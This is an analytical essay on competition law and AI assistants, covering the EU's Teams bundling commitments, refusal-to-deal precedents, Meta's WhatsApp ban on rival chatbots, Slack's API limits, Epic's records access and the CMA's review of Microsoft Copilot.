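The Anonymous Provider of AI Services quoted part of the Commission's reasoning from the 2025 decision to the CMA. Many companies used Slack or Zoom alongside Teams, but the Commission thought this did not help rivals enough, because "most customers tend to centralise on one product over time", and a customer that already has Teams, apparently for free, is likely to centralise on Teams. It also thought the tie deterred innovation, because rivals had to limit their investment and abandon parts of the market to Microsoft, while Teams was "shielded from competition". The Commission thought the tie also protected Microsoft's office applications. It called this a "defensive leveraging strategy", and said Microsoft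 had recognised that the strategy worked over time.

The company that chose these passages wants the CMA to apply the same reasoning to Copilot. No court has tested them, and the Commission accepted binding promises from Microsoft instead of finding that it had broken the law. The tie also did not keep every rival small. Zoom, which had no office suite, counted 300 million daily meeting participants in April 2020.

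The point about using rival products side by side, which economists call multi-homing, is the most useful one for AI. If the Commission is right about Teams, many customers multi-homed only for a time before settling on the product they already had. Charles River Associates' finding that businesses use several AI providers would then be weak evidence of how many they will keep. The comparison is imperfect because messaging programs are most useful when all of a company's staff use the same one, whereas two employees can use different assistants without much trouble.

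The commitments of 12 September 2025 required Microsoft to offer European customers its suites without Teams at a lower price, and to let those with long-term licences switch to them. Microsoft also promised not to give steeper discounts on suites with Teams than on suites without. After consulting competitors and customers, the Commission got Microsoft to widen the price gap by 50% on some suites. Microsoft also had to let rival tools work with certain functions of its products, allow competitors to embed the web versions of Word, Excel and PowerPoint, and let customers take their messages out of Teams. The sales commitments last seven years and those on interoperability and data ten, with a trustee to monitor them and fast arbitration for disputes. If Microsoft breaks them, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without first proving an infringement.

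The definition of the covered suites would matter in any similar deal on AI. Microsoft's original offer covered named suites for office workers and any "substantially equivalent" successors. It left out cheaper suites for frontline workers such as shop staff, though Microsoft later said it would voluntarily keep selling those without Teams. The commitments concern only Teams, its messaging and meetings product, and do not oblige Microsoft to sell the suites without other products it adds later.

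### What the remedies achieved

Microsoft's first court-tested unbundling in Europe was a commercial failure. In 2005 it released Windows XP N, which lacked Media Player, at the same price as the ordinary version. By the spring of 2006 it had sold fewer than 2,000 copies in Europe, or roughly one for every 20,000 copies of ordinary Windows XP. Computer makers saw no reason to stock a product that did less for the same money. The failure shows that a right to refuse a tied product does buyers little good if refusing it saves them no money. It does not prove that the tie was harmless, because the tie's effect came from what publishers and developers expected to find on everyone's computer, and XP N sold too few copies to change that.

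The next European remedy followed a complaint by the browser maker Opera. In 2009 Microsoft promised to show Windows users in Europe a screen listing several browsers, so that they could choose one. The screen was missing from some new installations of Windows 7 from May 2011 until July 2012, and about 15 million users never saw it. Microsoft blamed a technical error. The Commission fined the company €561 million in 2013. The Anonymous Provider of AI Services treats the episode as a warning against trusting any commitment from Microsoft. A narrower lesson is that the Commission failed for more than a year to notice that the screen was missing from millions of computers, although anyone installing Windows could have checked.

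The lapse gives a rough measure of the screen's effect. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said its daily downloads through the screen fell by 63%, to about 20,000, and recovered to about 50,000 once Microsoft restored it. Mozilla had an interest in showing that the screen mattered, but the drop and recovery match the dates of the lapse. The effect on the whole market is much less certain. Internet Explorer was losing users worldwide at the time, mostly to Google's Chrome, including in countries that never had a choice screen. Google could advertise Chrome on the most visited page on the web, an advantage few makers of rival AI assistants could match.

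The Teams remedy corrected the mistake in XP N by requiring a price difference between suites with and without Teams. Microsoft had already introduced a small one. From October 2023 it sold its European business suites without Teams for €2 less per user per month, and offered Teams alone to new enterprise customers for €5. An employer that dropped Teams saved only €2, so switching to a rival that charged more than that still raised its bill. Nalebuff described this squeeze on one-product rivals. The Commission judged Microsoft's changes insufficient, so the price gap became part of the final deal.

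There is not much evidence yet on whether the deal has worked. Thurrott's *Microsoft Settles Office/Teams Bundling Case with EU* reports that Teams has more than 320 million users, up from 44 million in March 2020. But Microsoft first announced the 320 million figure in October 2023, the same month that the suites without Teams went on sale in Europe, so it reflects the combined effect of the tie and the pandemic before any unbundling. From April 2024, Microsoft sold new enterprise customers worldwide only suites without Teams, but it later announced that they could buy suites with Teams again from 1 November 2025. The commitments allow this because they require a cheaper alternative but do not ban the bundle. Customers may now prefer the version with Teams simply because their staff have used Teams for years.

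Slack's owner, Salesforce, welcomed the outcome but told Newsday that the bundling had caused "many years of lost competition". Salesforce is not neutral, but it is right about the length of time. More than five years passed between Slack's complaint and the commitments, and six between the start of the alleged tie and its end. Over a similar period, AI assistants went from a novelty to a standard part of office software. Unless authorities act much faster, a tying case about an AI assistant will probably end after most customers have built their work around the assistant.

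### What tying law does not cover

The Court of Justice of the European Union describes fair competition in terms of lower prices, better quality and a wider choice of goods, and American judges weigh much the same things. Under both systems, a tie is unlawful because of its effect on competition, and a change to a product's behaviour matters only if it affects competition.

The judges treated Windows 98's overriding of a user's chosen browser as a possible wrong because it cost Netscape some usage. They had before them no separate complaint that the computer had disregarded its owner's instruction.

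Suppose the owner of an office suite replaces the model in its assistant, and meeting summaries begin to leave out objections that only one person raised. Thousands of companies get the new summaries on the same day. No rival loses a sale, and the price stays the same. A complainant could argue that quality had fallen, but would have to link the fall to the exclusion of competitors, and the supplier would reply that most customers like shorter summaries. A tying case would not examine the supplier's power to make such a change for everybody at once, which is the subject of the fourth premise.

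European law, under Article 102, also forbids a dominant firm to impose unfair trading conditions on its customers, even if rivals are not harmed. Germany's competition authority used a related national rule in 2019 against Facebook, whose terms allowed it to combine users' data from different services without their real consent. An authority could try a similar case against a supplier that forced through unwanted changes to its AI. It would need to show that the supplier was dominant and that the terms were unfair, and a contract that gives fifteen days' notice and an off switch would be hard to challenge.

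The UK's newer regime comes nearer to the problem. To give a firm strategic market status, the CMA must find both entrenched market power and a position of strategic significance. A firm can meet the second condition if it can "determine or substantially influence" how other businesses conduct themselves, which covers influence over customers as well as competitors. In *Response to the CMA's Invitation to Comment*, Kirkwood, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), most of them competition law academics, urged the regulator to look at "technological rule-setting power". They mean a platform owner's ability to set the terms of access for dependent firms by designing the interfaces, without any single act that an authority could call anti-competitive. The duties they suggest, transparency and equal treatment when those interfaces change, would mostly help firms that connect their products to Microsoft's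 and would not give a hospital or a council a say in how its assistant behaves.

Even a complete victory in a tying case only lets customers switch providers. A company that used Microsoft's 2025 commitments to replace Teams with Slack would have a new supplier that could also change its product overnight. It would be better protected only if it could easily switch again.

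## When an owner of indispensable software shuts out rival AI

A customer can switch to another company's AI only if that AI works with the software the customer already has. The software's owner can make sure that no other assistant works as well as its own, even while keeping its own optional and charging nothing extra for it. The argument's second premise covers this conduct as well as tying, but lawyers judge it under different rules, those on refusal to deal.

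An owner can bar other companies' assistants outright. It can also let them in but limit the data they may read, or charge a fee that leaves them no margin. Or it can change an interface's terms or design so that a rival's product stops working. As in the earlier example of the suite and the assistant, poor access for rivals can win the customer for the owner just as a tie would. But no contract clause requires the customer to take the owner's assistant, so the tests for tying are hard to apply.

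### What the law means by indispensable

Software is indispensable only if there is no workable substitute for it, however popular or convenient it is. Whether it is indispensable also depends on who needs it. A hospital may be unable to function without its record system, while a company that sells AI to hospitals can do without that system by selling to hospitals that use a different one. Competition law mostly looks at whether the software is indispensable to the company seeking access.

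The strict European test comes from *Bronner* (1998). Oscar Bronner published *Der Standard*, an Austrian newspaper with 3.6% of daily circulation. Mediaprint, whose papers had 46.8%, ran the country's only nationwide home-delivery service and refused to deliver *Der Standard*, even for a fee. The Court of Justice held that such a refusal is unlawful only if it is likely to eliminate all competition from the firm asking for access, the owner has no objective justification, and access is indispensable because no actual or potential substitute exists. Bronner could still use the post, shops and kiosks, even if they served him less well. He also had to show that a second delivery network would be unprofitable even with a circulation as large as Mediaprint's, not just with his own.

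Hardly any software would pass that test, because a rival can usually reach customers by another route, even if it is worse. The Court relaxed the test for digital platforms in February 2025, in a case about Android Auto, the Google system that shows a phone's apps on a car's screen. According to SCL's *CJEU rules that a dominant undertaking’s refusal to ensure that its platform* (2025), the energy company Enel launched an app called JuicePass in 2018 to help drivers find and reserve charging stations. Google would not make the app work with Android Auto, and Italy's competition authority fined Google more than €102 million.

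Drivers could still open JuicePass on their phones, which made the *Bronner* criteria hard to apply. In *Android Auto (C-233/23)* (2025), Castillo de la Torre, a European Commission lawyer giving his personal views, described how the Italian authority had tried to meet those criteria anyway by arguing that drivers had no other safe and convenient way to use such an app while driving. The Court took a simpler approach. *The Android Auto Judgment of the EU Court of Justice* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Clifford Chance, explains that Mediaprint had built its delivery network for itself, whereas a digital platform exists for other companies to use. A dominant company that owns such a platform can break the law by refusing access, even if access would only make the other company's app more attractive.

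The owner can still refuse a connection that would compromise the platform's security or integrity, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025). It can also ask for appropriate payment, even when it has to develop the connection from scratch.

The Court thus replaced the question of whether access is necessary with the question of how and why the owner built the platform. A complainant must show that the owner is dominant and built the platform for outsiders to use as well. An interface that the owner created only for its own products probably still falls under *Bronner*, and the two companies will often disagree about whether an interface was built that way.

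### The narrower American duty

American law generally lets a company choose its trading partners. The main exception comes from *Aspen Skiing v. Aspen Highlands Skiing* (1985). Aspen Skiing owned three of the four ski mountains in Aspen, Colorado, and for years had sold a joint ticket with Highlands, which owned the fourth. It ended the arrangement and then refused to sell Highlands lift tickets for its own mountains, even at the full retail price. Highlands' share of the local market fell from about 20% to 11% in four years. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against Aspen Skiing, which had given up sales without offering a convincing business reason.

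The Supreme Court kept the *Aspen Skiing* exception small in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), which concerned a claim that the telephone company Verizon had given rival carriers poor access to its local network. It described *Aspen Skiing* as "at or near the outer boundary" of liability. Verizon had dealt with those rivals only because a telecommunications statute forced it to, and it did not sell that kind of access to the public. The justices also worried that forced sharing discourages investment and makes judges act as price regulators. They saw little reason to add an antitrust duty where a statute already governed access.

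*Novell v. Microsoft* (2013) applied these limits to office software. While developing Windows 95, Microsoft showed other companies how to connect their programs to the part of the system used for browsing files, then withdrew its support. Novell, which owned the word processor WordPerfect, said the change delayed its new version and helped Microsoft's own Office. A federal appeals court accepted that the two companies had dealt with each other voluntarily, but it ruled for Microsoft because helping Office was profitable from the start and Novell had not shown that Microsoft gave up short-term profits to exclude it. An owner that favours its own AI assistant because doing so is immediately profitable could use the same defence.

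### Meta and the assistants on WhatsApp

Businesses connect their systems to WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, through an interface called the WhatsApp Business API. Several AI companies used it to let people chat with their assistants. On 15 October 2025 Meta added terms that barred AI providers from the interface if AI was the main thing they offered there. Existing assistants had until 15 January 2026 to leave. A restaurant could still use AI to take orders, and Meta's own assistant, Meta AI, stayed in the app. Meta reserved the power to decide "in its sole discretion" whether AI was a product's main offering.

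Meta gave the authorities two reasons for barring rival AI chatbots from WhatsApp. It said the interface was meant for businesses talking to their customers, and that chatbots had "put a strain on our systems", as a spokesperson said in Reuters' *Italy watchdog orders Meta to halt WhatsApp terms barring rival AI chatbots* (2025). It also denied that anyone needed WhatsApp. The Italian Competition Authority's decision (2025) sets out the evidence on both sides in unusual detail.

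To show that rivals did not need WhatsApp, Meta pointed out that ChatGPT had 981,000 app downloads a month in Italy and that most chatbots, including Claude, Gemini and Grok, had never been on WhatsApp. That is a good answer under *Bronner*. But the companies that relied on WhatsApp were mostly small. Luzia, a Spanish assistant, started on messaging apps in 2023. When its owner tried in 2024 to move users from WhatsApp to a separate app, its total monthly users fell by 50–60%. Poke, an assistant from a Californian start-up, works only inside messaging apps. Even OpenAI told the authority that most of its WhatsApp users had never used ChatGPT before and that few installed its app when prompted. These figures come from the complainants, but they are consistent, and they suggest that users would rather drop an assistant than follow it to another app.

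The defence about server load is harder to judge because Meta's technical evidence is confidential. Meta said that chatbots caused interruptions even at low levels of use, and also that the ban affected only 0.0013% of the roughly 600,000 business accounts using the interface in the EU, or about eight. Eight busy accounts could strain a system, since people hold long conversations with chatbots. But OpenAI said that its few million weekly users, on a service with more than 2 billion, were sending ordinary text messages, and that its own computers did the heavy processing. It had offered to contribute staff and money, but by OpenAI's account, Meta replied that the issue was strategic priorities. If capacity had been the main problem, limiting volume or charging for it would have worked better than a ban.

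Meta's past conduct also counts against its claim about the purpose of the interface. From 2022 it promoted conversations with AI on WhatsApp as the future of the service. It charged chatbot makers for these conversations until November 2024, when it made replies to users free for all businesses, expressly including AI conversations. Luzia's monthly payments had risen from about $5,000 to more than $1 million in little over a year.

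The Italian Competition Authority acted first, announcing on 24 December 2025 that Meta must suspend the terms at once while the case continued (*A576*, 2025). Brazil's competition authority, CADE, issued a similar order in January 2026, after complaints from the makers of the assistants Luzia and Zapia. A court suspended the Brazilian order, but CADE's tribunal backed it again in March, and Meta then offered paid access in Brazil.

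Meta had just made the same offer in Europe, where the European Commission had opened an investigation in December. The Commission considered the fee as bad as the ban. On 9 June 2026, it ordered Meta to restore the terms in force before 15 October 2025, including free access (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). The Commission had used this emergency power only once before under current law. The order lasts until the investigation ends, or until June 2029 at the latest (Ribera, *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, 2026). Ribera, the competition commissioner, said that Meta had given no convincing reason for the change.

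*EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026) quotes Meta's complaint that OpenAI and other very large companies would now use a paid product for nothing, at the expense of European businesses that pay. This is Meta's best argument, because the Android Auto judgment allows an owner to charge, and a company that runs a messaging network for billions of people has a fair claim to be paid by those who build products on it. But the argument justifies only a reasonable fee, and Ribera said, without giving a figure, that Meta's fee was too high for competitors to sustain. The Commission could still accept a lower fee in its final decision.

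The Commission published the full decision on 20 October 2026. MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the Commission rejected Meta's arguments on need, technical strain and the fee. Meta had appealed in August, according to its lawyers at Slaughter and May. The appeal has some chance, because European judges suspended an emergency order of this kind against the data company IMS Health in 2001, and the Commission later withdrew the order. The main investigation is still open.

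### Slack and the messages its customers wrote

Slack, the Salesforce-owned service whose complaint had led to the Teams case, tightened its rules for outside software on 29 May 2025. Its new terms barred other companies from copying messages in bulk through its API, keeping them for long, or using them to train language models. Slack also limited commercial apps sold outside its marketplace to one request a minute for channel messages, with at most fifteen messages per request. Such an app can read at most 21,600 messages a day, and a large company may send more than that in a morning. Programs that customers write for themselves kept much higher limits.

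The rules hurt companies such as Glean, whose product searches all of an employer's software at once. To do that well, it copies the material into an index in advance, then ranks the results and passes the best to an AI model. Slack instead offered outside companies a search interface that returns messages matching a query. The outside AI can still answer questions about Slack conversations, but Slack's software now selects the messages it sees. Slack also sells its own AI search, which doesn't depend on anyone else's permission.

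Slack said it was protecting customers' data, and the risk is real. A copy held elsewhere may keep messages that a customer has deleted, or show messages to staff who no longer have access to them. In August 2025 criminals stole access tokens from Drift, an outside chatbot, and used them to take data from the Salesforce accounts of hundreds of companies. Slack's justification is weaker when a customer has examined Glean's security and wants it to hold a copy. The messages belong to the customer, but Slack's terms gave the customer no way to accept the risk. Slack could instead have required outside companies to meet a security standard, delete data on request and submit to audits.

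Glean protested in June 2025 by warning its customers that the change would limit what they could do with their own data. A competition case would face an initial problem in Europe, where the law imposes these duties only on dominant firms. Slack is much smaller than Teams, and its own complaint against Microsoft rested on that fact. An American court would want proof of monopoly power and facts close to those of *Aspen Skiing*. Yet a company with eight years of decisions and explanations in Slack can't get them from Teams, so Slack can limit that company's choice of AI whatever its share of the messaging market.

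### Epic and the medical record

Epic Systems supplies the medical record software in about 42% of American acute-care hospitals, which have more than half of the country's acute-care beds. Doctors read and write in it all day. An AI tool that drafts notes or summarises a patient's history is of little use unless it can read the record, and it is more useful if it can also write to it.

The main lawsuit concerns access to records, not an AI assistant. Particle Health collects patient records for other companies through Carequality, a network whose members agree to answer one another's requests when a patient is being treated. In spring 2024 Epic stopped answering requests from some of Particle's customers. Epic said these customers had claimed to be treating patients while using the records for other purposes, in one case possibly to find people for lawsuits. Particle sued in federal court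 in New York in September 2024, alleging that Epic was using its power over medical records to protect a product for health insurers that competes with Particle's.

Privacy is a far better defence here than in the other two cases. Patients did not agree to have their records passed to lawyers, and a hospital that releases them wrongly may break the law. But Epic was judging the conduct of a competitor's customers, and it could cut them off before a neutral party had examined the evidence. In September 2025 the judge dismissed some of Particle's claims and let the central monopolisation claims go ahead. At that stage a court assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling is little evidence of whether Epic's reasons were genuine. Texas brought its own monopolisation suit against Epic in December 2025.

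Epic now sells AI itself. In August 2025 it announced assistants for doctors, patients and billing staff, including a tool that writes up consultations. It has also trained models on Cosmos, a pooled database of de-identified records from its customers' patients. A competitor would have to gather such records hospital by hospital. Epic has not shut out companies that sell note-writing tools, such as Abridge, the way Meta shut out Luzia. They work inside Epic with its cooperation, but they now depend on a direct competitor for their connection to patient records.

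In health care, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 also forbids developers of certified health record software to interfere unreasonably with the exchange of health information. The Act makes exceptions for privacy and security, and sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It gives an AI company a more direct claim than antitrust law does. But it could weaken an antitrust case, because the Supreme Court in *Trinko* was reluctant to add to a duty that a statute already imposed.

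### Necessary software and unlawful refusals

Only the WhatsApp case has met a legal test so far, and only provisionally. The case would probably fail the *Bronner* test, since the most successful assistants grew without WhatsApp. Its strength is that Meta opened the interface, invited AI companies in and then removed them. Steptoe's *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants*, a law firm's analysis, notes that abuse is easier to prove when an owner withdraws access than when it refuses access from the start. The firm still expects the main case to depend on whether access is indispensable or just attractive. If the judges treat WhatsApp as they treated Android Auto, the Commission can win without proving that access is indispensable.

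In the everyday sense, Epic is closer to indispensable than WhatsApp. A person barred from using ChatGPT on WhatsApp can open another app, but a doctor cannot open another copy of the patient's record. Slack is also indispensable in this sense, but only to organisations that already keep their working history there. Neither Epic nor Slack has lost a case over shutting out rival AI, and American law would let each favour its own AI in most circumstances.

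The first premise of the argument concerns customers who cannot do without their software at reasonable cost, so it does not depend on a court's agreement. Epic's hospitals fit that description whatever happens to Particle. The legal test matters because it determines who can force an owner to give rivals access. At present the European rule bears hardest on owners that once gave rivals access voluntarily. A firm that watched Meta's experience might conclude that it is safer never to let other companies' AI in, or to make sure the first contract allows the firm to remove it.

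The remedy also gives rival assistants only limited protection. The Commission ordered Meta to give assistants such as Luzia and Poke the terms in force before 15 October 2025, but Meta still runs the interface, sets its technical limits and gives its own assistant the most prominent place in the app. If the Commission has not ruled against Meta by June 2029, the order lapses and Meta can write new terms.

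## Microsoft 365 and Copilot

Microsoft lets rival assistants into its office software. A company can connect ChatGPT or Claude to its Microsoft 365 files, and nobody has to buy the paid version of Copilot. Competitors say the terms are unequal because Copilot reaches Microsoft's customers first, gets more of their data and has the best places on the screen. Regulators in Britain and the United States are examining these practices, and Britain's Competition and Markets Authority must decide by 13 February 2027 whether to give Microsoft strategic market status in business software.

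### What Microsoft sells under the Copilot name

Most business licences for Microsoft's office software include Copilot Chat, which answers from the web and from whatever the employee pastes in or uploads. The paid licence, at a US list price of $30 per user per month, also draws on the employee's own emails, files and meetings. The anonymous provider of AI services that wrote to the CMA in June 2026 calls the free version a funnel towards the paid one, because staff may get used to Copilot before their employer has compared it with anything else. Giving away a basic version is ordinary marketing, and OpenAI and Anthropic do it too, but neither has an office suite through which to put its assistant in front of a customer's whole staff at once.

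The paid version draws on Work IQ for context about the organisation. A plain search can find a contract, but an assistant that also has the links between people, roles, documents and messages may be able to work out who negotiated it and at which meeting it was discussed. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told investors in 2026 that such context makes Copilot "uniquely valuable at work", and the anonymous provider quotes this remark against Microsoft. Other companies' agents can connect to Work IQ through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI to data and tools, but only if the customer holds a Copilot licence. MCP sets how programs exchange data, but Microsoft still decides who may connect to Work IQ and at what price.

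Since 1 May 2026 Microsoft has also sold Copilot as part of a larger suite, E7, for $99 per user per month. According to IDM's *Claude is now inside your M365 tenant*, E7 is Microsoft's first new tier of enterprise licence in about ten years. It combines E5, previously the top suite, with Copilot, the Entra Suite for controlling access, and Agent 365, a system for managing AI agents. At Microsoft's US list prices, E5 now costs $60 per user per month, Copilot $30, Agent 365 $15 and the Entra Suite $12. They cost $117 separately, so the bundle saves $18.

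A customer that wants everything in E7 except Copilot would pay $87 for the other three products separately, or $12 more for E7 with Copilot included. A rival assistant of the same quality would have to sell for less than $12 to win that customer, even though Copilot alone costs $30. This is the squeeze on one-product sellers that Nalebuff described. It does not affect a customer that wants only E5 and an assistant, which would pay $90 with either Copilot or a rival that also charges $30. How much E7 hurts rivals therefore depends on how many customers want the Entra Suite and Agent 365 anyway.

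### How many organisations depend on the suite

The CMA estimates that 20 to 30 million people used Microsoft's productivity software through a UK organisation in the 2025 financial year. It counts schools and charities as organisations, so the total may include students as well as staff. For comparison, about 34 million people in the UK have jobs. TechRadar's *UK opens antitrust enquiry into Microsoft dominance of business software* gives a lower figure of 15 million commercial users, probably because it uses a narrower definition. The CMA also estimates that Microsoft's security and device-management suite has 20 to 30 million users, which is consistent with most customers taking both, although the ranges are too wide to prove it. *UK regulator proposes new oversight of Microsoft business software* (Salvador, 2026) reports, citing the CMA, that more than a million British businesses and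 public bodies use the products in the case.

The anonymous provider cites an estimate by the research firm Gartner that Microsoft 365 has 77% of the market for productivity software sold to businesses as an online service. The provider also says that the UK public sector spent £1.9 billion on Microsoft licences in 2024–25, and that 98% of English councils use Microsoft as their standard. The council figure comes from a Welsh council's paper on renewing its own Microsoft licences, which is a weak source for a national statistic.

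Microsoft (2026) told the CMA that Google Workspace competes vigorously with its suite and that many customers mix products. It pointed out that 48% of the customers of Okta, which sells sign-in software, use both Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace. Okta's main selling point is a single sign-in for programs from many companies, so its customers are likely to mix products more than most organisations do. The figure shows that large organisations can run two suites, but it isn't a reliable estimate of how many do.

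A new business can manage without Microsoft, despite the 77% share, because whole companies already run on Google Workspace. Leaving may be harder for a hospital trust or council that has kept its records in Microsoft's formats for twenty years. Judging whether it could leave at reasonable cost requires evidence about switching.

### The British investigation

The CMA opened its case on 14 May 2026 with an invitation to comment, setting out its concerns and asking for evidence. It asked whether Microsoft uses its strength in business software to win customers in neighbouring markets such as cloud computing, and whether Microsoft designs its interfaces so that other companies' products work less well. It also asked whether bundles and prices distort what customers buy, and whether defaults and screen layouts steer people towards Microsoft's own tools.

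The regulator used the document to ask about AI tools that sellers add to bundles their customers already have. It also raised the possibility that features which learn from use become more valuable the longer a customer keeps them. If so, an employer that adopted the bundled assistant for convenience would find it harder each year to replace, even if a better one came out.

The CMA proposed to treat five kinds of software as a single activity because organisations combine them to run a workplace: the office suite with its Copilot features, Windows for personal computers, Windows Server, the SQL Server database, and security software such as Entra ID. Microsoft replied that each has its own competitors, and that Linux runs more than two-thirds of its customers' processor cores on Azure. This is consistent with the CMA's figures, which put Windows Server at 30–40% of usage there. But Copilot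 depends on the office suite and the sign-in software, and hardly at all on Windows Server, so the complaints about Copilot would change little if Microsoft won the point about servers.

AI is the harder part of the scope to define. The invitation covered the Copilot features inside Word, Outlook and the other applications, and the separate Copilot app, but left open how much of Microsoft's other AI should count. The anonymous provider wants the CMA to define the scope by what the AI does and which data it reads, wherever the employee opens it. This is sensible because an agent that works through a mailbox overnight has no screen, so a rule written for buttons in Word would not cover it. The provider also wants the CMA to cover GitHub, Microsoft's service for storing and sharing code. Since April 2026, GitHub has used what people on its individual Copilot plans type and receive to train Microsoft's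 models, unless they opt out. The provider says competitors do not appear to get equivalent data.

The CMA must look at least five years ahead when it judges Microsoft's market power, and the two sides disagree most about that forecast. Microsoft argues that AI has lowered the cost of building business software and that the growth of rival assistants is incompatible with entrenched power. It cites more than 900 million monthly users for Google's Gemini and 900 million weekly users for ChatGPT. The anonymous provider says AI at work is only as useful as the information it can reach, most of which sits in Microsoft's products, so better AI will make Microsoft's gateway more valuable.

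Microsoft's user figures include many people who use those assistants at home, so they are weak evidence about access to a company's mailboxes. In the earlier example, even a modest chance that a rival's assistant would displace the suite made tying profitable, so the more seriously Microsoft takes the threat it describes to the CMA, the stronger its incentive to defend the suite by tying. This suggests a motive but is no evidence that Microsoft acted on it.

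On 5 June the CMA announced customer research by the agency Jigsaw Research. The CMA's *Microsoft's business software ecosystem* (2026) describes the aims as understanding how Microsoft's UK customers decide what to buy, what alternatives they have, and whether they could switch. The research is qualitative, which normally means long conversations with a fairly small number of people. It can reveal, for example, that a purchasing manager never considered an alternative because the renewal quote already included Copilot, but it can't establish how many managers are in that position. For that, the CMA also needs the sales and usage data that it can compel Microsoft to provide.

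The first round of responses, published on 23 June, favoured designation. Adshead (2026), in *Overwhelming support for Microsoft SMS designation in CMA responses*, counted 25 organisations that backed it. They included the Coalition for Fair Software Licensing (2026), which called Microsoft's market power in business software "unparalleled" and argued that it is entrenched. The count is weak evidence for designation, because companies that compete with Microsoft or resent its prices had more reason to respond than contented customers did.

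On 16 October the CMA proposed to designate Microsoft across all five kinds of software. Its chief executive, Sarah Cardell, said that after designation the regulator would focus on promoting competition and on customers' freedom "to choose and combine products". Woollacott (2026) reports in *Microsoft's business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator* that the CMA attributes Microsoft's strength to the barriers customers face when switching, including commercial practices and the advantages of integration. The CMA already planned to look into bundling and to make it easier for other developers to connect their products. On AI, it first wanted more evidence about whether customers can freely choose the best tools and whether other providers compete with Copilot on equal terms.

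The CMA also drew up a roadmap of possible further work, which covers cloud licensing, interoperability, AI features and security software, according to EconoTimes' *CMA Publishes Microsoft Software Review Responses Ahead of 2027 Decision* (2026). A designation in February would therefore not change anything about Copilot by itself. The CMA would still have to gather evidence on AI, draft a rule and consult on it.

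On 2 December, the CMA published the responses to its October proposal on its *Proposed decision* (2026) page. At least eight respondents withheld their names, including one who wrote 38 pages. A small firm that resells Microsoft's products or builds on them may have good reasons to stay anonymous, but anonymity makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a response comes from a customer or a competitor. The CMA knows who wrote each response and says it will consider the responses before making its final decision.

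### What rivals allege and how Microsoft answers

| Subject | Rivals' allegation | Microsoft's answer | Evidence that would help to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data access | Outside assistants get less than Copilot does from meetings, protected files and documents open on the screen | Outside AI uses the same interfaces as Microsoft's own products | What each assistant receives when a user makes the same request |
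| Licence conditions | A customer must hold a Copilot licence before another firm's agent can use Work IQ | Copilot is an optional paid add-on | What Work IQ would cost to sell alone |
| Defaults | Copilot Chat comes with the suite and so looks like the standard AI for work | Administrators control whether to deploy Copilot | How many administrators change the default, and what their staff then use |
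| Placement | Copilot has positions in Teams and Office that add-ons cannot match | Thousands of outside add-ins work in its products, and all large software firms now build in AI | How far use rises or falls when Microsoft moves a button |

Data access matters most, because a company can train its staff to ignore the Copilot button but can't give its chosen assistant a transcript that the assistant has no permission to read. Microsoft told the CMA that customers can integrate AI from Google, Anthropic, Salesforce and others through "the same extensibility points and APIs that Microsoft itself uses". Microsoft also supports MCP and another open protocol, developed by Google, that lets agents from different companies work together. The anonymous provider accepts that outsiders can get some of Copilot's abilities through Graph or the Work IQ interfaces, but says these differ materially from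 Copilot's own.

So both statements could be true. Microsoft's own products may use the public interfaces for many tasks, while Copilot has better access for the tasks that persuade customers to buy it. The provider's proposed remedy would test this. The provider asks the CMA to consider requiring Microsoft to build Copilot only on interfaces that are open to everyone. If Microsoft already does so, the rule would change little. Otherwise, Microsoft would have to improve the public interfaces or give Copilot worse ones. The European Commission has described the same approach as an efficient way for Apple to meet its duties to outside developers, because a company that has to use its own public interface has a strong reason to fix it.

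A fair objection to this remedy is that it would probably slow the release of new Copilot features. A firm can change a private interface overnight, but once thousands of outside developers rely on it, each change needs documentation and advance warning. Customers who value the weekly additions would lose out, though those who prefer an assistant that changes less often might not mind.

Microsoft's other argument is security. In May 2026 it tested how Copilot and other companies' assistants handled files in SharePoint, its system for storing shared documents (Microsoft, 2026). Its testers asked each tool to summarise the same files under different restrictions. Some of the other tools opened files that should have been blocked by a policy in Purview, the Microsoft product companies use to mark material that must not leak. Some connectors also relied on copies of file permissions that were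 updated only at each synchronisation, so an employee who lost access to a file at noon might still be able to ask an assistant about it that afternoon.

Microsoft chose a test that used its own security product, Purview. Even so, the results would give a security officer good reason to worry. They leave open whether the rivals neglected to read Purview's restrictions or could not read them as fully as Copilot does. If the rivals neglected them, customers can demand that they fix this, but if Microsoft gave rivals poorer information about the restrictions than Copilot gets, its security argument would rest partly on the effects of the conduct that rivals complain about.

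### Does any of this count as tying?

The paid Copilot licence is clearly a separate product, because Microsoft sets its own price for it. Whether Copilot Chat is separate is less clear. Microsoft told the CMA that every major software business now adds AI to products its customers already use, and the D.C. Circuit treated similar behaviour among makers of operating systems as a sign that integration had real benefits. Products can also merge over time. Companies sold spelling checkers separately in the early 1980s, but nobody now accuses Microsoft of tying one to Word. Basic chat may also come to be seen as part of the software it comes with, but a court would probably find two products today because so many businesses still pay for a separate assistant.

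The coercion element of a tying claim separates the paid Copilot from Copilot Chat more sharply. Customers can buy Microsoft 365 without the paid Copilot, so the two are not tied. Copilot Chat does come with the suite, and after the Media Player judgment, Microsoft cannot defend this in Europe by saying it is free. But a company's administrator can block Copilot Chat for everyone, which gives customers more control than Windows users had over Media Player. Blocking it does not lower the price, however. Windows XP N had the same weakness, since it left out Media Player but cost the same as the full version.

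The condition on Work IQ comes closest to an ordinary tie. The tying product is Microsoft's fuller access to the customer's working information, and the tied product is a Copilot licence. Suppose a rival charges $30 per user per month for its assistant. A customer that wants this assistant to use Work IQ has to pay $60 at list prices, because it also needs a Copilot licence for each of those users. Few finance directors would pay for two assistants for long, and they could drop only the rival's without losing access to Work IQ.

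Microsoft can reasonably defend charging for Work IQ, because it built Work IQ and owns the storage that holds the emails, and under the Android Auto judgment the owner of a platform may ask for appropriate payment. But that defence does not explain why the charge must also cover a complete assistant. Microsoft might reply that it designed the two as one product, or that selling Work IQ alone would cost more than it is worth, which could be checked against its costs.

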